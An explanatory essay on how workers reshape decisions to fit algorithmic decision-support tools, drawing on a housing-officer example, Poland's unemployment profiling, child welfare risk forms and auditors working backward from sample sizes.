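# How people adapt their decision tasks to fit algorithmic decision-support tools

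## What it means to fit a decision to a tool

Many people who make decisions about others as part of their job now use software to help them. A bank employee looks at a credit score before approving a loan, and a child protection worker sees a number from 1 to 20 beside a report of possible abuse. These decision-support tools give a score, ranking, analysis or recommendation to a person who makes or helps make the decision and can usually reject what the tool suggests.

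A decision-support tool can affect a decision before producing any output, because workers change the decision so that the tool can handle it. They fit an untidy case into the available fields, do things in a different order, or come to treat what the tool measures as what they have to decide. Researchers in information systems call these changes task adaptation. Much of the research on such tools is instead about whether people follow the output too readily or too rarely.

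### The parts of a decision

The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, separate decision from prediction, which they define as using existing data to fill in missing information, such as whether a borrower will repay. A decision also requires someone to collect and organise the data, judge how good or bad each outcome would be, and then act. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave engineers a similar breakdown into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A machine can take over each function to any degree.

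A simpler division into inputs, steps, judgement and action is enough to follow one worker through one case. The inputs are the facts the worker gathers. The steps are the order in which the worker gathers them, consults other people and compares cases. In the judgement, the worker determines which facts count as reasons and how much weight each one gets. The action is what then happens to the applicant, such as an offer or a refusal. A prediction, whether from a colleague or a machine, is another input to the judgement.

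Tools differ in how many of these parts they affect. A paper checklist fixes some of the inputs and leaves the weighing to the worker. A scorecard adds up points for the answers, using weights that somebody chose in advance. Statistical risk scores take their weights from past cases and often draw on records that the worker would never have time to read. The child protection tool in *Better Together?* (2025), the source of the 1-to-20 score above, condenses large amounts of disorganised historical data. The newest tools use language models, and *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) compares conversational support of this kind with graphical displays in industrial tasks. A conversational tool may have no fixed fields, but its user still chooses what to mention when describing the case.

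### A housing officer and five fields

A hypothetical housing officer has to rank forty households for the six flats that fall vacant this month. She used to read each file, meet the household, ring the shelter or the children's school, and argue over the order with a colleague. Then the city bought a tool with five fields: household size, monthly income, months without a home, number of diagnosed health conditions, and current accommodation, which she picks from a list of four. The tool scores each household from 0 to 100 and sorts them by score.

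Real systems can use just as little information. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (2025) reports that agencies in Los Angeles used scores from a vulnerability survey, the VI-SPDAT, to build a priority queue. A score between 8 and 17 put a person in line for permanent housing with support services. People working in homeless services later found that White clients tended to score higher than others and that the score measured vulnerability poorly. Seattle and King County dropped the same survey in October 2020. *Coordinated Entry Assessments* (2025), a set of slides from the local homelessness authority, KCRHA, shows that the authority has ranked people by three factors since April 2023, the first being how long they say their current spell of homelessness has lasted.

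One of the officer's applicants is a father of two who has spent fourteen months moving between his sister's sofa, a hostel and, for a few weeks, his car. The field for months without a home takes a whole number, and the accommodation list has no option for a sofa he may lose on Friday, so she types 14 and picks "staying with family". She is adapting the inputs. Turning a case into what the tool accepts is called encoding.

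She also changes her steps. She used to meet all forty households before ranking them, which took weeks. The tool needs only five facts about each household, so she now collects those by telephone, runs the ranking and meets the top fifteen. She uses the meetings to check part of the ranking rather than to produce it, and the other twenty-five households no longer get a meeting. How much of this is her own choice depends partly on the tool's restrictiveness, the degree to which it limits the ways its user can reach a decision.

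The change in judgement is slower and harder to see. The officer used to ask which household would suffer most from another month of waiting. After a year with the ranking, she asks which has been homeless longest, because that field affects the score most. The sister's threat to change the locks, once a strong reason to hurry, now matters little to her. She still gives a household the keys, but it may not be the household she would have chosen before.

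### What counts as task adaptation

The term "task adaptation" comes from research on how people take up new technology at work. An older theory in that field, task-technology fit, holds that performance depends on matching the tool to the job. Schmitz, Webb and Teng (2010), in *Exploring Technology and Task Adaptation Among Individual Users of Mobile Technology*, objected that most versions of this theory treat fit as fixed, when in practice people change both the tool and the task. They proposed measuring technology adaptation, which is what people do to the technology, separately from task adaptation, which is how people change what they do because of it. A housing officer adapts the technology if she persuades the supplier to add a sixth field, and adapts the task if she types 14 and moves on.

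In a later paper, *Capturing the Complexity of Malleable IT Use*, the same three researchers split task adaptation again (Schmitz, Teng and Webb, 2016). Its appendix distinguishes modifying a work process, which keeps its structure and aim, from transforming it, which gives it new ones. Telephoning instead of visiting is a modification. Replacing "who would suffer most" with "who has waited longest" changes the aim, but it fits their scheme awkwardly because the scheme describes users who attempt a transformation, and the officer never did.

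In decision-making, task adaptation means any change a person makes to the inputs, steps or judgement because of how the tool works. If the officer stops visiting households because the city cut her travel budget, that isn't task adaptation, since the tool didn't cause the change. The definition includes changes that improve decisions as well as changes that worsen them. For example, collecting five facts by telephone could be fairer than visiting if visits favoured applicants who were good at talking to officials.

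### Bias, aversion and automation

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, describe its two usual forms. In errors of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert, and in errors of commission, a person acts on wrong advice. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice in favour of one's own judgement, even when there is evidence that the algorithm does better. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, gave it the name after finding that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster who makes the same mistake. The two are not exact opposites. As Kahn and colleagues point out, someone with a strong automation bias cannot also be averse, but someone without the bias need not be averse.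 That person may trust the system about as much as it deserves.

Reliance concerns the weight a person gives to a tool's output, while task adaptation concerns the decision that the output feeds into. Tests of reliance can therefore miss adaptation. In the experiment by Kahn and colleagues, participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then revise their answer. This is a sensible way to isolate trust because the experimenters set the task, so participants have little chance to redefine the question or decide which facts to enter. An officer could pass such a test with perfect calibration and still, back at work, trim the inputs to fit the tool, even if she gives the resulting score the right weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task and the interface,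 so a worker who reshapes the task may also change how much she relies on the tool.

Adapting a decision to a tool is also different from automating it. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device independently accomplishing a function that a human used to carry out. If the city's computer posted an offer letter to each of the six top-scoring households, it would have automated the decision, and the officer would have nothing left to decide. People can adapt a decision without automating it, but automating one usually takes a good deal of adaptation first. According to Agrawal and colleagues, automating both the prediction and the decision requires someone to be able to specify the desired action for every prediction the machine might make, so the most common machine decisions are binary, such as accepting or rejecting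 a credit application. A decision that began with more than two possible answers has to lose some of them to take this form.

### Ignoring the tool, deferring to it, or combining

Much ordinary use of these tools falls between too much trust and too little. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow (2021) interviewed 13 practitioners in children's services in the United Kingdom and the United States about three tools, one built on fixed rules and two on machine learning. She sorted their accounts by whether they ignored the tool, deferred to it, or combined it with their own judgement. She called the last of these "artificing", after Herbert Simon's "satisficing", which means settling for a decision that is good enough given the time and facts available. Nine of the 13 combined the tool with their own judgement, five ignored it and one deferred to it, with some people in more than one group.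 The categories are useful, but the numbers are too small to generalise from, and at two of the four sites the tool was not yet in everyday use, so people there described what they expected to do.

Adaptation can occur with any of them. In the clearest case from the interviews, a practitioner combined the tool's output with current information from other organisations. She knew that the tool ran on out-of-date records, so she used it to pick out priority children, then gave their names to partner organisations two weeks before the meeting so they had time to gather current information. She had rearranged her steps to work around a defect in the tool, and this probably improved her decisions.

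Now suppose the housing officer always offers the flat to whoever the tool ranks first. She can then influence the outcome only through how she fills in the five fields, so her entries matter more than those of a colleague who sometimes overrides the ranking.

Even people who ignore a tool may have to adapt their work to it. Practitioners in Snow's ignoring group suggested that the tool had not changed their practice or would not change it, and one said she would still telephone the school about a child's attendance even if the tool showed it at 100 per cent. Ignoring a tool may well leave the work unchanged if its use is optional, but when use is compulsory, an officer who never looks at the score must still collect five facts from every household before the file can move, which takes time from some other part of the interview.

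### Why people adapt, and who does it

The officer could have had several reasons for entering 14 months for the father. Perhaps she could not submit the form with a blank and needed a number to run the tool. Perhaps she entered 14 to save the effort of working out which nights on the sofa should count. She may have wanted the father near the top of the list and worked backward from that result to the inputs, counting every night to put him there. Or the city may have told its staff to count stays with relatives as homelessness, and she was following that rule.

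The stored figure is the same whatever the motive, so anyone who wants to know the motive has to watch the work, ask the worker, or look for patterns across many entries. The motives also call for different remedies. *A Human-Centered Review of Algorithms in Homelessness Research* (2024) describes a database that held only one person per family, which made it hard for caseworkers to justify a flat with several bedrooms. Telling those caseworkers to enter data honestly would not have helped, because the fault was in the form. Workers can also save effort without cutting corners. *Better Together?*, the child protection study, suggests that a tool that pulls a family's history together frees workers for the difficult parts of the decision, and the tool's benefits were almost entirely in complex cases.

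The person who adapts a task to a tool need not be the one who uses the tool. Managers adapt tasks when they divide up work. Agrawal and colleagues observe that firms are breaking human resources work into prediction tasks that software can perform. Recruiting, for example, becomes the task of predicting which applicants will do best in the job.

Legislators also fit decisions to tools, and in Denmark this is official policy. In January 2018 nine parties signed the Agency for Digital Government's *Agreement on digital-ready legislation*, which covers new laws from July of that year. As a general rule, drafters are to use objective criteria and unambiguous concepts, so that computers can process cases in whole or in part. Where existing public data support a legal concept, drafters should reword the concept so that authorities can use those data. The parties limited objective rules to matters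 that require no professional discretion, and argued that such rules would free specialists for cases that do, such as child welfare. *From discretion to algorithms*, a study based on documents and interviews with public-sector managers, describes the process less favourably: software robots are supposed to take over routine work, so organisations have to create more routine work for them by removing discretion from the law.

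Adaptation at that level changes which problems the housing officer can see. If the legislature defines homelessness as nights on the shelter register because the register exists, the father's months on the sofa don't count legally, so she no longer faces a difficult entry or has to adapt her decision to the tool.

### Hard and soft information

Some facts keep more of their meaning than others when a decision is fitted to a tool. Liberti and Petersen (2018), in a survey of research on lending, call these facts hard information. Hard information is almost always numerical, and its meaning does not depend on who collected it or where, so one person can gather it and another can use it to decide. A record of bills paid on time is an example. Soft information often comes as text or talk, and its meaning depends partly on its context. A loan officer's sense that a borrower is honest, for example,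 rests on years of dealings with that borrower. This is why the person who collects soft information is often also the person who decides. Liberti and Petersen treat hard and soft information as two ends of a continuum.

A score is hard information only if everyone reads it the same way. A lender can score a borrower's honesty, for example, but people may disagree about what a 3 means. In San Antonio's housing system, Close to Home's *Homelink Resource Placement Index Scoring Update* requires assessors to supply a caseworker rating with a written justification. The rating is easy to record, but its meaning may still depend on the caseworker who gave it, and the justification preserves some of that context.

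Liberti and Petersen note that people often do not know beforehand what soft information they will find or why it will matter. Form designers, however, can only add fields for information they anticipate. Nobody at the city thought of a field for what an applicant's sister said about the locks. Her remark is also private information, meaning that the worker has it and the tool does not. But private information need not be soft; a payslip with no matching field, for example, is private but still hard information.

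Liberti and Petersen use the term "hardening" for the conversion of soft information into numbers, which can be very useful. In the nineteenth century, American credit agencies collected facts and rumours about merchants from local lawyers, bankers and traders, and reduced them to two ratings, one for wealth and one for general credit. Sellers could then extend credit to customers they had never met, but they had no way to recover what the ratings left out. According to Liberti and Petersen, this loss is small when nothing later depends on the decision. But another agency may use the housing officer's score of 71 for the father to decide how much support he needs once he has moved in. It would then be working from a number that omits the details about the sofa, the car and Friday.

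## Turning a case into data the tool can read

The housing officer reduced a father's fourteen months without a home to five entries because the city's tool accepts nothing else. People changed the world to suit machines long before they had software for ranking applicants, and the main accounts of this practice begin with dishwashers, warehouses and library counters.

### Reshaping the world for machines

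In *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be*, Floridi (2019) uses "enveloping" to mean reshaping a machine's surroundings so that its limited abilities suffice. He takes the word from robotics, where an envelope is the space within which a robot can work. A dishwasher, for example, could not wash up at a kitchen sink, so its designers built a waterproof box in which spraying hot water is enough.

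Floridi distinguishes a task's difficulty, the skill it takes, from its complexity, the number of steps and amount of memory it takes. Tying a shoelace takes few steps but a lot of skill, while washing dishes takes many steps but little skill. Machines handle complexity well and difficulty badly, so designers succeed when they turn a difficult task into a complex one. Nike's self-lacing shoe of 2016 tightens itself with a sensor, a motor and cables, so nobody had to build a robot that ties knots. Less capable machines need more enveloping, which means adapting their surroundings to suit them. Floridi therefore expects an airport shuttle to drive itself sooner than his village's school bus, which has to cope with snow and country lanes.

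The economist David Autor calls a very similar practice environmental control and is interested in how it affects jobs. Engineers simplify the setting instead of making the machine more adaptable. Cars need smooth surfaces, so people paved a good deal of the land. Robots fit windscreens on assembly lines, but technicians replace broken ones because repairs vary. In Amazon's robotic warehouses in 2014, robots carried shelves across a level floor while people put goods on the shelves and took them off, following a laser pointer that the dispatch software controlled. Autor contrasts environmental control with machine learning, in which software uses examples to infer rules that nobody can write down.

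Philip Agre, a computer scientist, was more interested in the people whose own behaviour has to change. Agre, in *Surveillance and capture*, distinguished surveillance, which people picture as a watching eye, from capture, in which organisations rearrange an activity so that computers can track it. Agre (2001), in *Changing Places*, divides capture into five stages, and a library shows how they work:

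1. **Analysis.** A systems analyst reduces lending to a few elements, such as patrons, books, borrowing and returning.
2. **Articulation.** The analyst writes a grammar, a set of formal rules that generates every permitted sequence of those actions.
3. **Imposition.** The library gets people to follow the grammar, for example with a theft detector and a guard at the door.
4. **Instrumentation.** Staff put bar codes on the books and scan them at each loan.
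5. **Elaboration.** The records pile up, and people find other uses for them, from giving advice to evaluating staff.

In the same warehouse, Floridi would point to the floor and shelves, which the designers made to suit the robots. Autor would ask which work is left for people. Agre would focus on the picker, who now has to move in an order that the software can record.

They also lead to different expectations about better machines. If Floridi is right, people should have less adapting to do as tools become more capable. Agre ties the amount of structure to what an organisation wants from its records: more structure allows more functions, and workers pay for it in data entry, controlled vocabularies and slower work. A clever tool might then bring them no relief at all, if managers use its abilities to ask for more. Floridi had himself raised the worry earlier. Floridi, in *Enveloping the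 World*, asked whether our technologies will "force us to adjust to them" because nothing else works. (Organisations can also draw an envelope on purpose to contain a tool's mistakes, which researchers call sociotechnical envelopment.)

An office has no floor to level. When the machine is a scoring tool, the thing that people reshape is the case.

### Encoding as a mapping

Encoding turns an officer's case into one of the records that the form allows. The tool computes its score from that record alone, so two cases with the same record get the same score under any formula. Encoding does harm when two such cases need different actions.

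Suppose the father's record matches that of a mother who has spent fourteen months with her two children in her parents' spare rooms. Her parents are happy to keep the family until the summer, but he has to leave his sister's sofa on Friday.

| | Father | Mother |
|---|---|---|
| Household size | 3 | 3 |
| Monthly income | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Months without a home | 14 | 14 |
| Diagnosed health conditions | 1 | 1 |
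| Current accommodation | Staying with family | Staying with family |
| Score | 71 | 71 |
| Chance of sleeping rough within a month if refused (not recorded) | 80% | 5% |

One flat is left. If the city breaks ties at random, the chance that the refused family sleeps rough is ½ × 80% + ½ × 5%, or 42.5 per cent. An officer who knows about Friday gives the flat to the father, so knowing the missing fact lowers the chance by 37.5 percentage points, to 5 per cent.

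A better formula would not recover the lost information. If families like these two are equally common, the most accurate prediction for their shared record is 42.5 per cent, which is correct on average but badly wrong for both families. An auditor who compared the tool's predictions with the outcomes of all families with that record would find them perfectly calibrated.

Now suppose two flats are left. Both families get an offer, so it doesn't matter that their records were identical. The lost detail is harmless as long as nobody reuses the records for another decision.

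The form allows 363,072 different records, and the officer has only forty households. It covers household sizes from 1 to 8, incomes up to 3,000 in steps of 100, up to 60 months without a home, up to 5 health conditions and four kinds of accommodation. The two families have identical records because no field covers how long their present arrangement will last. A sixth field for the number of days until the family must leave would distinguish them, but would require one more question.

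Encoding can also produce different records for the same case. The officer counted every month since the father lost his home and typed 14. A colleague who counts only the weeks in the car would type 1. The record then depends on the officer as well as the household, so two fathers in identical circumstances could rank far apart. Poland had both problems nationwide.

### The Polish profiling interviews

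From 2014 to 2019 every Polish job centre had to sort its unemployed clients into three profiles using a 24-item questionnaire. The software took eight of the answers, such as age, sex and education, from data the job centre already held. A counsellor interviewed the client and entered the rest. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, each answer carried between 0 and 8 points, with more points meaning less "employability", and the software simply added them up. A total above 22, out of a possible 155, put a person in the second profile, and a total above 59 put them in the third.

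The profile decided what help a person could apply for. People in the second profile had the widest choice, including training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs. People in the third lost access to almost all of this help, although they kept free health insurance without having to look for work. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, puts 2 per cent of the unemployed in the first profile, 65 per cent in the second and 33 per cent in the third.

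Counsellors asked the questions as if they were open-ended, but had a fixed list of answers on the screen. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the ministry advised counsellors to hide the list because it feared clients would choose whichever answers got them services. One question asked what the client was ready to do to improve the chances of finding work. The listed answers included moving house, commuting for more than an hour and a half each way, taking a job without a contract and going abroad. A client who would gladly move for a job might not think to mention it, and so would get no credit for it. One experienced counsellor said that she had to explain this question at length and "steer" the conversation. One client told the researchers that his counsellor had simply started asking questions, and that he did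 not know which profile he had been given or what the profiles were.

Other answers were conditional. A client might commute three hours a day for good pay but not for bad pay. The list had no place for conditions, so the counsellor had to decide on the spot whether the client was ready to commute.

Counsellors had little time for each interview. In 2014 the average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people. One understaffed office estimated that an interview took seven minutes, and it processed 60 to 70 people a day. According to ministry figures, the national average in December 2014 was 5.2 minutes, or about twenty seconds a question, and in 2015, 69 per cent of interviews took four minutes or less. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska infer that counsellors skipped some questions, especially when they thought they already knew the answer. For instance, a counsellor might take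 a history of refused job offers as proof of poor motivation without asking why the client had refused them. Many interviews also took place in shared offices, where clients may have been reluctant to say much.

Homelessness caused particular trouble. One question asked what made it difficult for the client to take up work, and the list offered 22 answers. Neither homelessness nor a criminal record was among them, though clients kept mentioning both. Counsellors described three ways of coping:

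- Some ticked whatever seemed closest. One counsellor chose "too much competition" if she thought that the lack of an address was the only obstacle, and "lack of job-seeking skills and self-presentation" if the person was dirty.
- Some asked further questions until they found a listed difficulty that went with the homelessness, such as poor health or doubts about the need to work.
- Some made sure that the person ended up in the third profile, whatever the points came to.

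An answer expressing doubts about the need to work carried 8 points, the maximum for any answer and more than a fifth of the 37 points between the two thresholds. If a counsellor chose that answer for a homeless client, the client came considerably closer to losing access to training, and the file recorded a poor attitude to work but did not mention homelessness. The accounts come from interviews in a handful of job centres, so they show that counsellors did these things but not how often.

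Sometimes a person can't be entered into the tool at all because they lack the data it requires. Polish clinics check whether patients have health insurance by looking up a national identity number, and GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, notes that some migrants have no such number even when they live there legally. Homeless people without documents face similar problems.

Counsellors could change a profile they thought was wrong. The ministry's manual allowed this, for example, when a client's attitude did not seem to match the answers. Of the counsellors, 49.3 per cent did so at least once, but they changed only 0.58 per cent of all profiles. To change a profile, a counsellor had to type a justification that the ministry could inspect, and the software displayed a warning that it would record the change.

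Override rates, like tests of reliance, can miss adaptation wherever workers enter the data themselves. Interviews show that Polish counsellors exercised judgement in how they phrased questions and which answers they ticked, where the system required no justification. The override figures don't capture this, so on their own they could easily suggest that counsellors simply deferred to the software. Some did defer. According to HIIG, many clerks treated the computer's answer as final, while others made it one part of a broader diagnosis or adjusted the profile to suit the client.

 

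*How Context Matters*, a later study of the same algorithm, argues that research on oversight had focused on the mental limitations that lead people to rely too much on a machine and had neglected the circumstances in which they work.

The ministry refused to publish the questions or the points. An online newspaper obtained the questionnaire in 2014, and the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, then went to court and won access to the scoring rules. The state audit office called the exclusion of the third profile discriminatory. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites an official evaluation in which 44 per cent of job centres found profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal unanimously struck down the provision that allowed the data collection, effective twelve months later. It ruled on the formal ground that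 parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the tool could use. The government withdrew the scheme in 2019.

Two years later Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*, re-analysed the algorithm and found that the data on unemployed people were unreliable, as might be expected from five-minute interviews with a hidden list of answers. They also found that the algorithm's makers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of to the results of their analyses.

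### Risk scores and caseworkers' notes

The Polish software stored only ticks, so nobody can compare them with what clients said. Something closer to that comparison is possible in American child welfare, where caseworkers who investigate a family fill in a risk assessment and also write notes. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) compares the two for the Washington Assessment of Risk Model (WARM), a form that more than thirty states have adopted. Its data came from an earlier project on 2,000 cases in Washington state, in which researchers had converted the notes into numerical codes.

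WARM rates risk from 0 (none) to 5 (high). For each risk factor that appeared in both sources, Saxena and colleagues took the cases where the notes described a risk of 3 or more and calculated how often the form recorded "no risk". The rate was 31.5 per cent for an unsafe home, 27.2 per cent for economic hardship, 25 per cent for medical evidence of sexual abuse and 22.6 per cent for a lack of basic resources, but only 3.7 per cent for medical evidence of neglect.

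The reverse mismatch, where the form showed at least moderate risk but the notes explicitly reported none, was uncommon for most factors. The exception was a child's inability to protect itself, with a mismatch of 45.4 per cent. Perhaps caseworkers rate any small child as unable to protect itself and mention it in their notes only when somebody poses a threat.

Saxena and colleagues stress that none of these percentages is an error rate, because the same caseworker produced both records. A caseworker may establish that someone sexually abused a child and enter a high risk on the form, then write in the notes that the child is in no further danger because the mother has acted to protect her. Both statements are true. The form is meant to estimate the chance of future abuse, whereas caseworkers concentrate on whether abuse has happened now. Caseworkers may also have written their notes at a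 different time, when the situation had changed or their memory of it had faded. Some of the mismatch could also come from how the notes were coded for the comparison. The figures are good evidence that the form leaves out things caseworkers thought worth writing down, but weaker evidence about which record was right.

The omissions matter more because developers of newer algorithms have tended to build on the structured scores, which are easy to obtain, and to overlook the notes. Some of those scores are also more subjective than they look. When Saxena and colleagues modelled the overall risk rating, the primary caregiver's cooperation with the agency was one of the strongest predictors. Each extra point of risk on that item multiplied the odds of a higher overall rating by about 1.5. The item records a caseworker's judgment of how the parent responded to them, and a parent who distrusts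 one investigator might cooperate with another.

### Free text and speech

A tool built on a language model could read the notes directly. The housing officer could write that the father loses the sofa on Friday, and his record would then differ from that of the mother in her parents' spare rooms. Free text makes R enormously larger, so cases that need different actions will seldom have the same record.

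Free text helps less when officers describe the same situation differently. If one officer writes that a father "must leave his sister's flat on Friday" and another writes that he is "currently housed with relatives", the same man has two quite different records. A fixed field also reminds the officer to ask. If the form has a box for health conditions, she asks every household about them. If a free description doesn't mention health, the family may be well or the officer may have forgotten to ask, and a model can't determine which from the text.

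Speech seems to go further, since the worker doesn't have to write anything. AI note-takers record a medical consultation or a social worker's visit and draft the note from the recording. On Floridi's account, this looks like progress because the machine has become capable enough that people can stop preparing the world for it and just talk.

Agre gives a reason to doubt that people will simply talk. He describes a public display that used a camera to watch the heads of passers-by and chose what to show based on their movements. The system registered a glance at the screen as interest in the current topic. Its designers had imposed no rules, but once people realised that the display responded to their movements, they began to treat a glance as a command and wanted clearer cues about which movements controlled it.

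A note-taking tool that works from sound gives its users a similar reason to adjust. A doctor who presses a patient's abdomen and finds nothing wrong usually has no need to speak, but if she wants the finding in the draft, she has to say "no tenderness" aloud or add it afterwards. Hearing a finding may reassure the patient, or alarm them if the news is bad. A social worker who notices an empty fridge has a more awkward choice, because to record it with the tool she has to describe it in front of the family. She may prefer to type it up later, in which case the tool saves her less work than it appears to.

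These are predictions based on how such tools work. Agre's example rests only on the informal experience of the display's designers, and an experienced professional may be slower to change her habits than a passer-by in a corridor. Recordings of the same clinicians before and after they start using a note-taker would show whether they speak differently, and comparing the drafts with the final notes would show how much they still add by hand.

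Agre also thinks that a system that guesses what people mean from loosely structured input works well when a wrong guess does little harm, as with the display, but becomes a problem once its choices matter. Deciding who gets a flat matters a great deal. If a city let officers describe households in their own words, it would probably soon require separate headings for health, income and the date by which the family must leave, and the officers would be filling in fields again.

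### The case for standard fields

Organisations have good reason to keep returning to fields. American child welfare agencies took up risk assessments in the 1980s to reduce bias and make decisions more consistent. According to Saxena and colleagues, caseworkers differ widely in how they judge a family's risk, the race and gender of both workers and families influence those judgements, and the average caseworker has been in the job for less than two years. A standard form at least makes them all consider the same factors. In Poland, too, critics of the older system had complained of arbitrary decisions, regional differences and staff who favoured the clients most likely to find work anyway.

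Fields also make unfairness easier to find. Once the Polish scoring rules were public, anyone could see that the software added one point to every woman's score, so only a man could score zero. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska could also show that people were penalised 7 points for expecting the job centre to find them work and 4 points for registering mainly to get health insurance. If a counsellor had privately held these things against clients, there would have been no scoring table to show it.

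The same holds for individual decisions. Suppose twenty households in a year have exactly the father's record, ten of them get flats, and nine of the ten refused are migrants. The officer may have a good explanation, such as a family that had to leave on Friday, but without the common record nobody would have known to ask for one. Identical records make it harder for her to choose between two families, but they are very useful to someone checking her choices.

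This argument is strong, but it applies only once the record exists. The Polish software treated equal totals equally, but homeless people still got different totals depending on which answer their counsellor thought came closest. An auditor reading the stored answers to that question would have found no record of homelessness. Publishing the points would not have helped. Showing clients their completed answers might have, because they knew that their obstacle was having nowhere to live. But the ministry had told counsellors to keep the list out of sight, and clients had no right to appeal against the profile.

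## Choosing inputs to get a wanted result

Filling in a form leaves room for choice, so a worker who knows how the tool scores the answers can choose them to get the result she wants. This is called working backward, a term from the psychology of problem solving. There it describes a legitimate method in which, as Farewell (2001) explains in *Factors Influencing Working Backwards Among Auditors*, a person pictures what the solution ought to look like and reasons from there to the present state of the problem, as when solving a maze from the exit. A decision-support tool, however, is meant to give the worker information she doesn't already have. If she chose the result beforehand, the score only reflects her own opinion, but anyone who reads the file will take it for a second opinion.

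### Correcting, approximating and working backward

If the housing officer changes the father's months without a home from 41 to 14 because she had swapped the digits, she is correcting an error. She would do this whatever the effect on his rank, which falls in this case. If she picks "staying with family" to describe his sister's sofa, she is approximating, and she could do that without ever having seen a score. She is working backward from the result she wants if she counts every night on the sofa as time without a home because 14 months puts him among the top six households and 9 would not.

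A practical test is to ask what the officer would have typed if she could neither see nor predict the score. The test matters because it is often easy to work backward from a wanted result when approximating. The officer could defend any figure from 1 to 14 months, but if she chooses one by watching the ranking, her entry isn't independent of the result. The Polish counsellors who steered homeless clients into the third profile were plainly working backward.

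People may also choose inputs that favor the result they want without noticing that they are doing so. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2012) paid experienced loan officers in India to assess real loan applications under different pay schemes, collecting more than 14,000 decisions. Officers whose pay rewarded the volume of lending gave more favorable risk ratings, by up to 0.3 standard deviations, although the ratings had no effect on their pay. Cole and colleagues suggest that officers were uncomfortable thinking the loans they wanted to approve were bad, and so came to believe the loans were better. Hiding the score from such officers would not change the ratings they enter, because they believe those ratings are right.

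### A model of the cut-off

A simple model predicts where deliberate alterations should appear. Take a loan officer whose tool scores applicants from 0 to 100 and rejects anyone below 60. She earns a reward *B* for each applicant who passes. Honest entries leave one applicant *g* points short. Closing the gap costs her *k* per point in effort, because she has to find figures that will move the score. Each point also adds *q* to the chance that a later check catches her, in which case she loses *F*. She gains from altering the figures if

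*B* > (*k* + *qF*) × *g*, which is the same as *g* < *B* / (*k* + *qF*).

Suppose the reward is 100 euros, the penalty is 1,500 euros, and each point she adds takes 5 euros' worth of effort and raises her risk of the penalty by 1 percentage point. Each point then costs her 5 + 15 = 20 euros, so she will close any gap of less than 5 points. She alters the figures of applicants whose honest score is between 55 and 60. She leaves an applicant on 62 alone because they already pass, and one on 40 because reaching 60 would cost her 400 euros in effort and risk.

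Altered cases should therefore have original scores clustered just below the cut-off and altered scores clustered right at it, since going higher costs more and earns nothing. If the bank raises the cut-off to 70, the original scores should cluster between 65 and 70. Doubling the bonus widens this band to 10 points, while doubling the risk of being caught narrows it to just under 3. The officer's conscience can be added as a fixed cost each time she alters a figure. If that cost is 60 euros, only 40 euros of the reward remain and the band shrinks to 2 points. At 100 euros or more, she never alters a figure.

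The reward can be non-financial. For example, the housing officer may simply want the father indoors by Friday. Her cut-off is the score of the sixth-ranked household, so each household she lifts into the top six pushes another out.

### Auditors and the size of a sample

Auditors checking a company's stock of supplies can seldom examine every item, so they must decide how many to sample. *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard of the American regulator PCAOB, allows statistical and nonstatistical methods and requires professional judgement for both. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes a decision aid for nonstatistical sampling.

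In the 1999 version, the auditor divides the book value of the account by the tolerable misstatement, the largest error in it that would not point to a serious error in the accounts as a whole. The auditor then multiplies the result by an "assurance factor" between 1 and 3, from a four-by-four table, to get the sample size. The table's rows describe the risk that the account contains errors and the company's controls miss them, and its columns describe how far the auditor relies on other tests. If the risk is "slightly below maximum", changing the reliance from "substantial" to "moderate" raises the factor from 1.6 to 2.0, which increases a sample of 40 items to 50. It would be hard to prove that either description of the reliance was wrong.

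Kachelmeier and Messier found evidence of working backward in 1990, using an earlier version of this aid. Some of their auditors used the aid to choose a sample size. Others supplied only the inputs, without knowing how the aid would combine them, and the researchers calculated the sample sizes. These were significantly larger than the sample sizes chosen by the auditors who used the aid. Both groups had the same case, so the most likely explanation is that the auditors with the aid picked inputs that led to a number they found reasonable.

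Messier, Kachelmeier and Jensen (2001), in *An Experimental Assessment of Recent Professional Developments in Nonstatistical Audit Sampling Guidance*, tested the revised aid, which added an optional worksheet for calculating tolerable misstatement, on 149 experienced auditors. The revision raised sample sizes slightly and made them much more similar, but auditors still worked backward from the result they wanted. This is to be expected, because the worksheet fixes one input, but the auditor still chooses the words that determine the other.

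Comparing groups can't identify which auditors worked backward, so Farewell had auditors from a single firm use the aid on a computer that recorded every entry. Of the 70 auditors in the main test, 21 (30 per cent) changed their inputs after seeing the sample size. Familiarity with the aid had been expected to reduce this, but 15 of the 46 auditors who used their own firm's aid changed their inputs (33 per cent), compared with 6 of the 24 who used the unfamiliar AICPA aid (25 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 24 people in one group, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

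The 30 per cent figure could be too high or too low. Farewell counted any revision as working backward, which would include correcting a slip. In the wider group of 110 auditors, 12 made changes but said afterwards that the first sample size had satisfied them. Of the others who made changes, eight ended with a smaller sample, five with a larger one and eight with the same one. The figure could be too low because the software could not detect auditors who worked out the convenient answer in their heads before typing anything.

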